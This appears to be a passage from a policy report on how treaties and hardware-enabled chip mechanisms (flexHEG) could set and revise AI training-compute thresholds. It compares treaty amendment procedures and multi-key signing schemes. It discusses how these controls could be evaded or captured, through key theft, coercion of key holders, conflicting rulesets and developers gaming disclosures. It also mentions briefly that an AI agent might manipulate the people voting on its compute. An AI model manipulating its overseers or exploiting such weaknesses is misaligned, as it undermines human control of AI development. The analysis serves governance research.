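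A treaty body's vote would be harder to enforce for a scope threshold, the performance level above which chips must carry the mechanism, than for a run-time threshold. A flexHEG chip accepts new rules only with the required signatures, so a state that dislikes the current ruleset cannot remove it from its chips by itself. But if the body halved the scope threshold, a country that disagreed and had its own chip factories could keep making chips between the new level and the old one without the mechanism. Those chips could not receive rule updates. Other states could respond with diplomatic or economic pressure, but they could not enforce the decision through the hardware.

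Aarne and Petrie therefore conclude that states would have to keep renegotiating scope thresholds the same way they negotiated the first ones. Even if a treaty allowed majority decisions, those decisions would in practice still need the consent of the main chip-producing states.

Their argument applies fully only to a state that can make advanced chips on its own, and no state currently can. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, only three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could spread the supply chain so that no country or bloc could produce chips independently. As long as states depend on each other for chips, a state that ignored a new scope threshold would risk losing its suppliers.

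Aarne and Petrie still think workable scope thresholds are possible. They note that buyers turned from legal workarounds to smuggling after the United States revised its export rules in 2023, which suggests that the new definition covered the right chips. They would also set the threshold for registering a chip fairly low, since keeping a register is cheap. If the treaty body later restricted more kinds of chips, it would already know who owned them.

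| Proposal | Who proposes a change | Who adopts it | Starting number | Could it rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | An expert panel | An international or multilateral body, with no majority given for thresholds | None fixed; 10^25 FLOP is an example | Discussed only as a reduction |
| Scher and colleagues | The Coalition Technical Body | The United States and China, each with a veto | 10^24 FLOP | Yes |
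| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | The Director-General | A majority of a 15-member council if consensus fails | 10^24 FLOP | Yes |
| Aarne and Petrie | Not specified | Member states, by "some form of consensus" | None | Yes |

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Older treaties show how quickly such arrangements work in practice. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 parties. Its annexes include three schedules, lists of chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. An amendment to the main text fails if even one state votes against it, and it also needs ratification. Article XV provides a lighter procedure for the schedules and for other technical or administrative parts of the annexes:

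1. A state sends its proposal to the Director-General of the organisation that runs the convention, who has 60 days to assess the consequences.
2. The 41-member Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. If the Council recommends the change, it passes unless a state objects within another 90 days.
4. If a state objects, the Conference of all the parties decides at its next session. It tries to reach consensus and can otherwise decide by a two-thirds majority.
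5. The change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces its approval, unless the Council or the Conference sets a different period.

If nobody objects and each step takes the full time allowed, a change takes about 360 days. It then binds every party with no opt-out, so a state that loses the vote must comply or leave the convention, which requires 90 days' notice.

States first changed the schedules in 2019. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury had used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the schedules did not list. In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these chemicals, and the Council recommended the change in January 2019. The recommendation met with objection, so the matter went to the Conference. Russia, which denied Britain's accusation that it was responsible for the attack, had meanwhile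 proposed its own additions. The Conference adopted the Western proposal and a revised Russian one by consensus on 27 November 2019, and both took effect on 7 June 2020.

The process took almost 20 months, but governments that were accusing each other over an attack still agreed on a technical list. The delay did less harm than it would with a FLOP threshold, because the convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. MIRI's agreement contains a similar general ban on activities that bring superintelligence closer, so a party could object to a dangerous run below the threshold. But a chip would let the run continue, because it could only apply the threshold already set.

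### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a closer model because its members regularly revise numbers. Article 2 lets them make "adjustments" to the permitted production and consumption of chemicals the treaty already covers. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. If members try and fail to reach consensus, they can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.

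An adjustment normally takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary sends out the decision. It binds all parties without a new ratification, and again no party can opt out. A state can leave the protocol with a year's notice once it has been bound for four years.

The parties have used this power to tighten limits several times. The original treaty would have halved the use of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting gases, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to end their use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996. In 2007 they brought the phase-out of HCFCs, the replacement gases, forward by about ten years. Proposals for that change were due by March 2007, the parties adopted it in September, and it took effect on 14 May 2008, about 14 months after the deadline.

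Adding a new chemical takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties agreed in October 2016 to add HFCs, another group of replacement gases. The amendment took effect in January 2019 for countries that had ratified it, but the United States did not ratify it until October 2022. Changing a FLOP cap resembles an adjustment, while extending a scope threshold to a new class of chips is more like adding a chemical. If an AI treaty copied this division, its scope threshold would change more slowly than its FLOP cap, and some countries could stay outside the new limit for years.

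The Montreal Protocol also had an advantage that a compute cap would lack. Manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals as the limits tightened. The nearest substitute for computation is a better training method, and the more developers rely on better methods, the sooner the cap needs another revision.

### Comparing treaty procedures with firmware updates

Aarne and Petrie give three months as an example of how long a set of firmware rules might remain valid before chips need a new one. The table compares that cycle with the two treaties. The last two columns show how much the computation needed for a given capability would fall between a proposal and the date it takes effect, if it fell threefold or sixfold a year.

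| Procedure | Time to take effect | Three-month cycles | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons schedules, full time limits and no objection | 360 days | 4 | 3 times | 6 times |
| Chemical weapons schedules, 2018–2020 | Almost 20 months | 6 to 7 | 6 times | 19 times |
| Ozone adjustment, usual minimum | About 12 months | 4 | 3 times | 6 times |
| Ozone adjustment, 2007–2008 | About 14 months | Almost 5 | 4 times | 8 times |

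A proposed threshold that would have restored the original limit when submitted could therefore be too high by a factor of 19 when it took effect. Negotiators could allow for this by basing the threshold on the efficiency they expected a year or two later, but they would then have to agree on a forecast too.

Both treaties have a final waiting period of about six months, which gives governments time to change their laws and companies time to adapt. Members can shorten this period, and governments might need less time if chips applied the threshold automatically. The negotiations would be harder to speed up. Chip owners would still need firmware renewals while states negotiated, so the system would need a way to issue renewals that keep the existing threshold.

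MIRI's emergency power, by contrast, sets a new threshold at once, but only for 30 days. If owners had up to three months to install each update, an emergency limit could lapse before it reached most chips. The power would work well if inspectors were on site, or if usage licences lasted only a few days.

### Why states might refuse to be bound by later numbers

States that joined either of the older treaties agreed in advance to accept some decisions they might later oppose, but only within limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention reserves its lighter procedure for technical and administrative matters. It excludes the rules on challenge inspections, in which one state can demand a search of a site in another, because those rules affect national security too directly. A threshold that determines which countries can train the most powerful models would affect national security at least as much,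 even though it looks like a technical parameter.

Changes to the cap would also affect countries unevenly. Lowering it would restrict a country with many chips more than one with few, because the country with few could not have used the higher limit anyway. Raising it could let the country with more chips pull further ahead. Aarne and Petrie think that states falling behind in AI would press for guarantees early, while they still have military or economic power to bargain with. Leading states would have to give up a large advantage to provide some of those guarantees. Each side might accept the current cap but refuse to let a vote decide the next one, because nobody knows who will be ahead by then.

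Domestic law can also be an obstacle. Scher and colleagues note that Congress amended the Clean Air Act to put the Montreal Protocol into effect. Yet in 2006, in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that certain later decisions by the protocol's members, on exemptions for a pesticide, were not law that American courts could enforce. The judges warned that treating them as law would raise constitutional questions about giving legislative power to an international body. So even if an American president agreed to be bound by future thresholds, Congress might have to approve each one, unless it had passed a law accepting them in advance.

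The terms for leaving would be much harsher than under the older treaties. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* requires a state to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or disable all its large AI clusters during that time. After it leaves, other states could still attack its facilities if they had credible evidence that the facilities were being used to develop superintelligence. These terms are meant to stop a country from leaving in order to build what the treaty forbids. They would also leave a state outvoted on a threshold with no acceptable way out, which is a strong reason to demand a veto before joining.

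Some treaties let members opt out of new limits. Members of the International Whaling Commission can exempt themselves from a new limit by objecting within 90 days, which is how Norway has continued commercial whaling despite the 1982 moratorium. Whaling limits can still protect some whales when one country opts out. An opt-out from a ban on dangerous AI training would be much more damaging, because the danger from a single model could cross borders and other states might abandon their own limits to keep up.

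States might instead agree on a range and let the treaty body move the threshold within it. But if algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a range from 10^25 down to 10^24 FLOP would last about 15 months if the body lowered the cap to hold capability constant. A range that lasted ten years would have to span a factor of about 60 million, and states that agreed to it would be leaving almost the whole decision to the body.

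### The US–China dialogue

None of these arrangements would work without the United States and China. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported that month. Neither government is publicly known to have brought up compute thresholds in the dialogue. An incident channel is a much smaller commitment than an agreement on thresholds, because two states can warn each other about an accident without agreeing on how to count FLOP or revealing how many chips they own. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will to adopt their proposed agreement did not yet exist.

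## Could several key holders set the thresholds jointly?

After a treaty body votes for a new threshold, somebody still has to sign it before chips will enforce it. A single signer could refuse to sign the threshold the members agreed on, or sign one they had rejected. Under the flexHEG design, several parties would instead each hold a signing key, and the chip itself would apply the voting rule. A new ruleset would become valid once enough of them had signed it, so no government, vendor or treaty secretariat could change a threshold alone.

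Joint threshold-setting has been proposed but not yet built. Ansari found no prototype of a closely related scheme, in which a group of governments must approve an operating licence, either unanimously or by majority.

### How a chip counts signatures

Under a k-of-n rule, any k signatures from n recognised signers are enough. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a short program for the check. In words, it works like this:

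1. The chip computes a hash of the new firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file.
2. It takes the first signature and looks for the signer's name on its list of recognised signers. If the name is missing, it skips the signature.
3. It also skips the signature if it has already counted one from the same signer.
4. It checks the signature against the hash, using the public key stored beside the signer's name. If they match, it adds one to the count.
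5. It repeats this for the remaining signatures and accepts the firmware as soon as the count reaches k. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the firmware.

The holders don't have to meet, because each can sign at its own location and send the signature by any route. A holder can object to an update only by not signing it, so the chip cannot distinguish an objection from a delay or a lost key.

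The program gives each name on the list one vote. If a treaty gave a large state three votes, the designers could list three of its keys under different names. The list and the value of k are part of the firmware, so an update can change them too.

If k were as low as seven out of 15, two separate groups of seven holders could each approve a different ruleset, and some chips would follow one while the rest followed the other. With k = 10, any two sufficient groups share at least five holders (10 + 10 − 15), so conflicting rulesets could exist only if at least five holders signed both, which they might do secretly. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature proves that a holder approved an update, but proving that a holder did not approve one would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device containing its key. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each signing key inside a guarantee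 processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting updates, but they leave the details to further research.

### When everyone must sign

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, k equals n, so every approver would have to sign each new ruleset. The approvers would be a small group, probably major states or blocs, and each would have a public key in every guarantee processor from assembly.

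Requiring every approver's consent makes abuse hard, since no coalition can turn the chips against one of the approvers. But a new restriction then needs the consent of the approver least worried about the danger. Aarne and Petrie expect this problem to get worse as the group grows, because a larger group takes longer to agree and is more likely to include somebody with a high tolerance for risk. If each approver independently had a 90% chance of accepting a given update, three approvers would all accept it 73% of the time, and 15 would do so only 21% of the time. Governments often follow their allies, so a large group would probably agree somewhat more often than that.

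Unanimity also lets the most cautious approver block any loosening. But a stalemate would still favour whoever wants fewer restrictions, as it does in a deadlocked treaty council.

Small states would have little reason to join a system run by a few large ones. Aarne and Petrie would let small states act together as one approver. Existing cryptography allows a group to split a key so that, for example, any 11 of 20 members can jointly produce a single ordinary signature. If every approver had to sign, it would take ten of those 20 states withholding their shares to stop a worldwide update, whereas a major power could stop it alone. The bloc could also approve a rule that up to nine of its members opposed.

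### Fifteen votes, of which ten are needed

A supermajority rule avoids giving every holder a veto. If an update needs ten of 15 votes and each holder again has a 90% chance of accepting it, it would pass more than 99% of the time.

A supermajority can also impose a rule on the minority. Aarne and Petrie warn that a controlling group could throttle a type of chip or model that one state mainly uses, either over a political dispute or to force a leading developer to share its technology. A major state would therefore want enough votes to block a ruleset on its own. That takes n − k + 1 votes, or six here. Aarne and Petrie put the number at n − k, or five, but if a state withholds five votes, the other ten are exactly enough to approve the ruleset.

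| Signatures needed, out of 15 | Missing signatures the system tolerates | Votes needed to block | Most holders that could each have a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 11 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 13 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 | 15 |

Suppose two rival powers start with five votes each and five smaller states have one each. The others could outvote either power ten to five, so each power would demand a sixth vote. If both got one, the smaller states would share the remaining three of the 15 votes, and the two powers could pass any ruleset they agreed on without consulting them. The result would resemble the American and Chinese vetoes in MIRI's draft agreement.

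A third power could not get a blocking share under this rule, because three shares of six votes would take 18 votes and there are only 15. To give it one, the parties would have to raise the quorum to 11, so that five votes could block an update. Three powers with five votes each would then hold all the votes, and every update would need all three. Such bargaining pushes a supermajority system back towards unanimity among a few large states, which is why Aarne and Petrie focus on approvers with vetoes.

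They do see one reason states might accept being outvoted. A supermajority could stop any single state from using AI to gain power over the rest. A government that doesn't know whether it will be ahead or behind may want this protection more than it fears being outvoted. The argument is weaker for a government that is already ahead and expects to stay there.

### Lower quorums for smaller changes

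The quorum could vary with the type of change. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring fewer signatures for changes within a set range. With 15 votes, for example, any eight could move the training cap between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, but changing the firmware or the range itself would take 12.

This would make routine revisions quicker but take away some vetoes. Blocking a new cap would take eight votes, compared with four for a firmware change. A leading state with six votes could therefore block a new kind of rule, but eight of the other nine votes could cut its cap a hundredfold. That state would press for a narrow range of permitted caps, and improvements in efficiency would then sooner require a cap outside that range.

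The parties would also have to decide which numbers count as parameters. If changing the delay before a flexHEG device accepts outside data required fewer signatures than changing the cap, a small majority could loosen the cap indirectly by changing the delay.

Negotiators could also require eight signatures to lower a cap but 12 to raise it. That would suit a cap meant to keep a fixed capability out of reach. But if a cap turned out to be too strict, four holders could keep it in place.

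### Changing who votes

In *flexHEG*, a talk on what this hardware should be able to do, Dalrymple (2025) calls for a "quorum to change the quorum". The aim is to let the system start before the world has agreed on how to run it. One government, or a few, could hold the first keys and later sign an update adding other countries as key holders, without having to manufacture new chips.

The first key holders would have to give up power voluntarily, and until they did, the others would have only a promise. Once an update changing the list of key holders was released, other countries could verify the change, because a flexHEG device can prove which firmware it is running and rollback protection stops it from returning to the old list. But they would have to check every relevant device, since a chip that never installed the update would remain under the first holders' control.

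A quorum that can add voters can also remove them. If ten of 15 votes are enough to change the list of key holders, ten holders can sign one update that deletes the other five, and the five cannot stop it. A state's blocking share is therefore only as secure as the rule for changing the quorum. If changing the list took 14 signatures, any two holders could prevent an expulsion. They could also stop the others from replacing a stolen key or admitting a country that everyone else wanted. If two holders lost their keys, nobody could change the list again.

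Dalrymple also wants rule updates as often as every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an emergency. A chip could process signatures that quickly, but ten governments could hardly study a ruleset and sign it in that time. They could agree on an emergency ruleset in advance, with nine holders signing it and a few others authorised to add the tenth signature in a crisis. Any one of those few could then bring the ruleset into force alone, and anyone else who obtained the partly signed file would need only one more signature.

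### Rules about future rules

States might be more willing to accept being outvoted if some outcomes were impossible. Petrie and Aarne explain that this requires making part of the chip's checking logic impossible to update. The chip would use that part to check each new ruleset, and could reject one even if all 15 holders had signed it. Dalrymple would also let later updates add permanent restrictions, so the holders could credibly promise never to use the chips in certain ways.

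It is easy to write a numerical limit, such as a rule that the chip refuses any training cap below 10^23 FLOP. The protection that states want most is much harder to write precisely enough for a machine to test. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a ban on rules that favour or harm particular states. A limit on memory per chip, for instance, could look neutral but affect only one country's manufacturer.

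Mistakes in permanent rules also can't be corrected. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take only 10^23 in a little under four years. A permanent floor of 10^23 would then guarantee everyone the right to reproduce it, even if the key holders all wanted to prevent that.

Key holders can make some useful promises about their methods while remaining free to change the thresholds. Dalrymple wants owners to be sure that the hardware will never covertly spy on them, whatever firmware it later receives, and that it will stop their work only under a disclosed policy. Both promises depend on the hardware's design, so buyers would want independent experts to inspect it before relying on either promise.

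### Ratchets

A ratchet is a rule that lets later rules change in only one direction. Aarne and Petrie consider one that lets rulesets become more permissive but never stricter. If the rule is a single numerical cap, the chip only has to check that the new cap is no lower than the old one. The designers could get much the same effect by making updates optional, because owners would install only the rulesets that gave them more freedom.

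Owners would then have no reason to fear what a future majority might demand, but the holders could not respond to evidence of a new danger. If updates were voluntary, the holders also could not make anyone install a security fix, so a flaw in the first version could remain exploitable for as long as the chips ran.

Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet might suit the period after a major accident, when governments agree that advanced AI is dangerous but not on how dangerous it is. Governments could begin by banning all work above a moderate FLOP threshold, then add exceptions for workloads they found safe. The restricted chips might go first to data centres that only run approved models. Developers would gradually move their research to these chips as the rules loosened.

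But as algorithms became more efficient, the caps would become looser in effect even if the key holders did nothing. If the holders could only tighten caps, they could still keep up with this trend, but they could never raise a cap that had been set too low.

### The baseline ruleset

Designers could guarantee owners a certain amount of computation instead of limiting the rules that key holders can write. They could make the baseline ruleset, which applies when a device's current ruleset expires, impossible to revoke. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights because no future majority of key holders could take that computation away.

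*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a version based on cluster size. A group of chips would agree on its members and check that their combined speed was below a limit. As in the fixed set, traffic to anything outside the group would have to stay slow. The chips could still make fast backups, encrypted so that only the same group could read them.

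The designers could set the limit low enough that nobody could usefully combine many small clusters for a run above the regulated threshold. Or they could set it at the size of the largest cluster that people could build from ordinary chips, since a stricter limit on flexHEG devices would achieve little while ordinary chips were available.

A good baseline ruleset would make it easier for states to accept decisions by supermajority. An outvoted state could let the new ruleset lapse and continue its smaller-scale work under the baseline. Aarne and Petrie still expect major states to object, because falling back on the baseline would exclude them from frontier research indefinitely.

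The baseline also has serious drawbacks. Aarne and Petrie consider it very hard to implement in early versions of flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne write that the holders could not fix a security flaw in it without the owners' cooperation. The level is also difficult to choose, because a generous baseline would leave the holders little to govern and a very strict one would be almost the same as having none.

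No later vote could lower this limit. If methods became six times as efficient each year, then after five years a cluster of fixed speed could do work that would take about 7,800 times as much computation with today's methods. Whoever chose the baseline before the first chips shipped would therefore have made a more lasting decision than any of the later key holders.

### Who should hold the keys

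States are the obvious key holders because they would have to enforce an agreement if the technology failed. Aarne and Petrie think some large multinational companies might also have enough bargaining power to demand a vote. Giving chip vendors a vote would bring back the conflict of interest between setting thresholds and selling chips.

A company's key might also give its home government an extra vote. If a state had five of 15 votes and could order two of its companies to sign or refuse, it would in practice control seven, more than the six needed to block an update. Aarne and Petrie expect the same problem if each state divided its votes among independent representatives, since governments would have an incentive to make them vote together. Adding holders therefore spreads power only if the new holders can refuse their governments' orders.

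Another option is to give the keys to individual people. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that checks an AI's commands before they reach machinery such as a car's brakes. A rule would take effect only when enough authorised people had signed it, which the paper compares to a majority vote in parliament. Each signer would carry a USB device that creates the secret key and never releases it, and would sign on an offline terminal that can be switched off between signings. The security proof assumes nobody physically attacks the hardware. That may be reasonable if the opponent is an AI system confined to software, but keys controlling a threshold between rival states would attract intelligence agencies, which can steal devices and threaten their owners.

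*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) moves furthest from state control. It proposes that the people affected by an AI agent should decide how much computation it gets. Verified individuals would spend a special currency for or against letting the agent run, and if they approved, its chips would receive a signed licence. To favour broad support over wealth, the system takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots on each side and squares the sum. Five supporters who gave four units each would score (5 × 2)² = 100, while a single opponent who gave 36 units would score 36, despite spending almost twice as much as the supporters together.

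The agent would need a larger margin of support to start than to continue, so small shifts in opinion would not keep switching it on and off. A safety limit set by outside evaluations would apply however many people supported the agent. The method does not cover catastrophic and irreversible harm, so it could not set a cap on frontier training. Chandra and colleagues also leave open the central problem that the agent might manipulate the people who vote on it. Officials who hold threshold keys and take advice from AI systems could face a similar problem.

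### Coercion, lost keys and new governments

A signature made under threat is still valid. If an update needs signatures from ten of 15 key holders, an attacker has to control ten holders to force the update through and six to block it. Requiring more signatures makes updates harder to force through and easier to block. If eight are required, an attacker needs eight holders to do either. A state could make coercion harder by dividing its own key among several bodies, such as its cabinet, its legislature and a regulator, although each signature would then take longer.

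A lost key acts as a permanent refusal. If three of the 15 holders lost theirs, an update would still need ten signatures, but only 12 holders could sign, so three refusals could block it. After six losses, the remaining holders could not approve anything, including replacement keys. If all 15 had to sign, a single loss would freeze the rules. Backup copies reduce this danger but make it easier for someone to steal a key.

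Theft has the opposite effect, because a thief with one key would need only nine more of the ten signatures. The other holders would have to remove the stolen key from every chip before the thief found enough partners. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues listed stolen and deleted keys among the open questions, along with the consequences of letting updates change who can vote.

Ansari also asks what should happen when a signatory does not respond. If the system counted silence as consent, an attacker who cut a government's communications would in effect cast that government's vote in favor. If the system left out silent holders and required signatures from two-thirds of the rest, cutting off six holders would reduce the number of signatures needed from ten to six.

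A chip also cannot detect a change of government. After an election, the new leaders would normally take over the key, but they could not withdraw a signature their predecessors had given. After a coup or during a civil war, whoever had the device would control the key, whether or not other countries recognised them. The remaining holders could replace the key if they had enough votes, but they would be deciding which side spoke for the country. An agreement would need to set a procedure for this in advance, since the disputed government might hold one of the votes needed to settle the matter.

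### The internet's root key

People have shared control of an important signing key for more than 15 years. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates internet names into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC signs the answers so that attackers cannot forge them, and the chain of signatures begins with one root key. Computers called resolvers, which look up addresses for users, store the public half of this key and use it to check the answers.

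ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps the secret half in signing hardware at two secure sites in the United States. The seven people assigned to each site hold physical keys to boxes containing smart cards, and at least three of them must take part before the hardware will sign anything. Another seven people hold parts of the secret that protects the backups, and five of them are needed to restore a backup. They come from the technical community in various countries and do not represent governments.

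These quorums protect a key but do not decide policy. ICANN chooses when to replace the root key, and the holders attend ceremonies to enable the signing and watch for irregularities. Resolvers check only one ordinary signature, so their operators have to trust that ICANN followed its procedure. Rival states would have less reason to trust a single operator, which is the argument for having each AI chip check for itself that enough holders have signed.

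The COVID-19 pandemic showed how an emergency can weaken a quorum. According to ICANN, the holders could attend the ceremonies only remotely for a time. Before the April 2020 ceremony, they sent their physical keys to ICANN's staff, the people the quorum was meant to check. That ceremony produced enough signatures for nine months instead of the usual three.

Replacing the root key resembles changing the list of signers on an AI chip. ICANN first uses the old key to sign a list that includes the new one. Resolvers that update automatically must see the new key for 30 days before they trust it. ICANN later signs with the new key and revokes the old one.

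ICANN planned the first replacement for 11 October 2017 but postponed it two weeks beforehand because data suggested that too many resolvers did not yet have the new key. Users of those resolvers would have been unable to reach addresses protected by DNSSEC. The organisers used the extra year to check that resolvers were ready, according to SIDN's *DNSSEC root KSK rollover restarted*. The change went ahead on 11 October 2018 with few problems.

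The delay did little harm because nobody had stolen the old key. If the key holders who set an AI threshold were replacing a stolen key, a similar delay would let the thief vote on the threshold for another year.

Later changes have also taken longer than planned. The organisers originally meant to use each key for five years, but the first two were each used for about eight. The newer aim is three years, according to slides from DNS-OARC, an association for DNS operators and researchers. Slides published by NOG.FI, a Finnish network operators' group, attribute part of the second delay to the pandemic. ICANN created a replacement key in 2023 but abandoned it because the signing hardware had reached the end of its life.

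The second replacement took place on 11 October 2026. IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root, had announced the new key more than two years earlier and planned to keep it on standby in the DNS for nearly two years, according to IANA's *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024). By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had adopted it. There was no widespread failure, but Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes an administrator whose older mail servers could no longer look up signed domains and a router owner whose firmware contained only the old key. ICANN was still assessing reports of affected systems four days after the change, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026).

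An AI chip that had spent two years in a warehouse could be in the same position as that router. If the holders had changed the list of signers during that time, the chip would reject every new ruleset until its owner installed the missed updates in order. A mail server's administrator can add the new root key by hand, but the owner of a flexHEG device must not be able to add keys, because they could then approve thresholds too. If too many of the original holders had lost their keys before signing the new list, nobody could ever update the chip again.

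Designers could reduce this danger by storing a spare public key for each holder in the chip from the start, much as IANA put the new root key on standby. They would also have to plan for changes in cryptography. ICANN intends to create a root key with a different signature method in 2027 and retire the present method in 2029, according to Domain Brief. Resolvers can get a new method through software updates, but fast cryptography on a chip may depend on circuits that nobody can replace. Dalrymple therefore recommends building in quantum-resistant signatures from the start, since the holders might need them before the chips wear out.

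## By what rule should a threshold be revised?

Whoever holds the signing keys needs some basis for choosing the next threshold. If a developer matches last year's best model with a tenth of the computation, a government that wants to keep that capability out of reach will want to cut the threshold tenfold, while one that only wants to supervise the largest projects will leave it alone or raise it. More measurements would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what the threshold is for.

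*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes three factors that can move a threshold. Better training methods lower it if regulators want to track a fixed capability. Society's adaptation can raise it, because a capability becomes less dangerous once people have built defences against it, some of them using AI. Limited staff can also raise it, because a regulator that can properly examine only a few models needs a threshold that covers only a few.

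Erben and colleagues would use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and would lower it only as a last resort because a lower threshold would also catch many older models. This rule suits a threshold that triggers tests, but not a cap meant to keep everyone below a certain capability.

An agreement can serve both purposes with two thresholds, but the rules for revising them may conflict. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, prohibit training above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence above 10^25. If the ban fell sixfold a year to hold capability constant, and the licensing threshold rose fivefold a year with the largest projects, they would meet at about 9×10^25 after 16 months, leaving nothing to license. In practice the ban would stop the largest projects from growing, so negotiators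 would have to decide what the licensing threshold should follow instead.

### A formula fixed in advance

The simplest rule is to write future caps into the agreement. To hold capability constant when efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, negotiators would divide the cap by g^(1/4) each quarter. At g = 16, the cap would halve each quarter, so a cap of 10^26 FLOP would fall to 5×10^25 after three months, 2.5×10^25 after six, and 6.25×10^24 after a year. Nobody has to supply new evidence or win another vote to lower the cap, and developers can plan years ahead.

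An error in the estimate of g compounds. If negotiators assume 3 and the true value is 16, their cap after two years will be 1.1×10^25 instead of 3.9×10^23, about 28 times too high. The table gives the error for other combinations.

| Assumed g | Cut each quarter | After two years, if g is really 3 | If really 6 | If really 16 | If really 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24% | Correct | 4 times too high | 28 times too high | 400 times too high |
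| 6 | 36% | 4 times too low | Correct | 7 times too high | 100 times too high |
| 16 | 50% | 28 times too low | 7 times too low | Correct | 14 times too high |
| 60 | 64% | 400 times too low | 100 times too low | 14 times too low | Correct |

A cap that is too low also does harm, because it blocks training runs no more capable than those the parties originally allowed. Revising the cap less often does less harm than using the wrong rate. With a correct estimate of 16 and one revision a year, the cap would be up to 16 times too high before each revision, but each revision would remove the error. The error from a wrong estimate keeps growing despite the revisions. If the parties re-estimated g every year, the error in the example would reach only a factor of 5.3 before they could correct it.

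The best time to manipulate a formula is while states are negotiating it. Developers have the best data on their own efficiency, and those that want a loose cap could encourage their governments to argue for a low g. Once the formula is in force, a developer with much better methods gains by keeping them secret.

A formula also needs a rule for training runs already under way. Erben and colleagues say a typical training run lasts two to six months. At g = 16, a six-month run that started under a cap of 10^26 would finish under a cap of 2.5×10^25. If the cap on the starting date applied throughout, developers would hurry to start runs just before each cut, but if the newest cap applied, chips could stop a run that was legal when it began.

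Small cuts may also be smaller than the measurement error. Training computation is usually estimated either from the number of chips and their running time or from the size of the model and its training data. Erben and colleagues report that the two estimates can differ by a factor of two. At g = 16, a developer free to choose between them could cancel a whole quarter's cut, so the agreement would have to specify which to use.

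Erben and colleagues consider a different formula for a threshold that follows the largest projects. It would set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. Because the formula relies on developers disclosing their runs, they could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. A developer that announced a very large run would raise the threshold and might free its smaller models from supervision. Using the trend across many models would make the threshold harder to manipulate.

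This formula cannot set a hard cap. If chips blocked every run above the cap, the largest run could never exceed it, and the formula would set the next cap at most a tenth as high as the current one. Three revisions would take a cap of 10^26 down to 10^23, even if training methods had not improved.

### A scheduled expert review

An expert panel can respond to surprises that a formula would miss. Erben and colleagues recommend that the regulator and outside experts review the threshold twice a year, looking at how many models exceed it, how much recent models have improved, and how far efficiency has advanced. They think breakthroughs in training methods tend to come suddenly, which counts against any formula that assumes a smooth decline. They write that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

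The panel would depend on the companies it regulates for much of its evidence. Erben and colleagues found that DeepSeek was the only developer of a released reasoning model that had shared detailed information about its training, and they based much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with company employees. Developers could release favourable results before a review, hold back unfavourable ones, and schedule their projects around the review dates, which they would know in advance.

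One independent check is an ablation study, in which researchers train a model with and without a particular method and compare the computation needed. Erben and colleagues consider this prohibitively expensive for the largest models, but ask whether regulators could fund a few targeted studies. A treaty panel would need its own chips to run these studies, and perhaps an exemption from the cap it was checking.

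Even a well-informed panel can be too slow. With reviews twice a year and g = 16, the cap would be four times too high just before each review. In their fuller analysis, Erben and colleagues therefore lean towards a permanent office that monitors developments continuously and can revise the threshold whenever necessary. Its staff would build up expertise, but developers might face new obligations without warning. A minimum period between changes and published forecasts of the threshold would each reduce that problem.

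A panel may also fail to agree, especially when published estimates of g differ so widely. The agreement could apply a formula by default and let the panel replace its result, so that the cap would still be revised during a deadlock. However, any errors in the formula would continue until the panel agreed on a correction.

### A change triggered by capability tests

Regulators who care about a particular capability could test for it directly. Evaluators would keep a set of tests of, for example, whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. When a model passed, they would establish how much computation its training took and lower the cap below that figure. This rule resembles the trigger that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, and it doesn't require estimating g for the past.

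It still requires a forecast. Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP and a model passes the tests after training with 4×10^24. A new cap just below 4×10^24 would block an equally efficient copy, but a slightly better method would soon need less compute than the cap. If the parties wanted the new cap to last a year and expected g = 6, they would have to set it at about 7×10^23.

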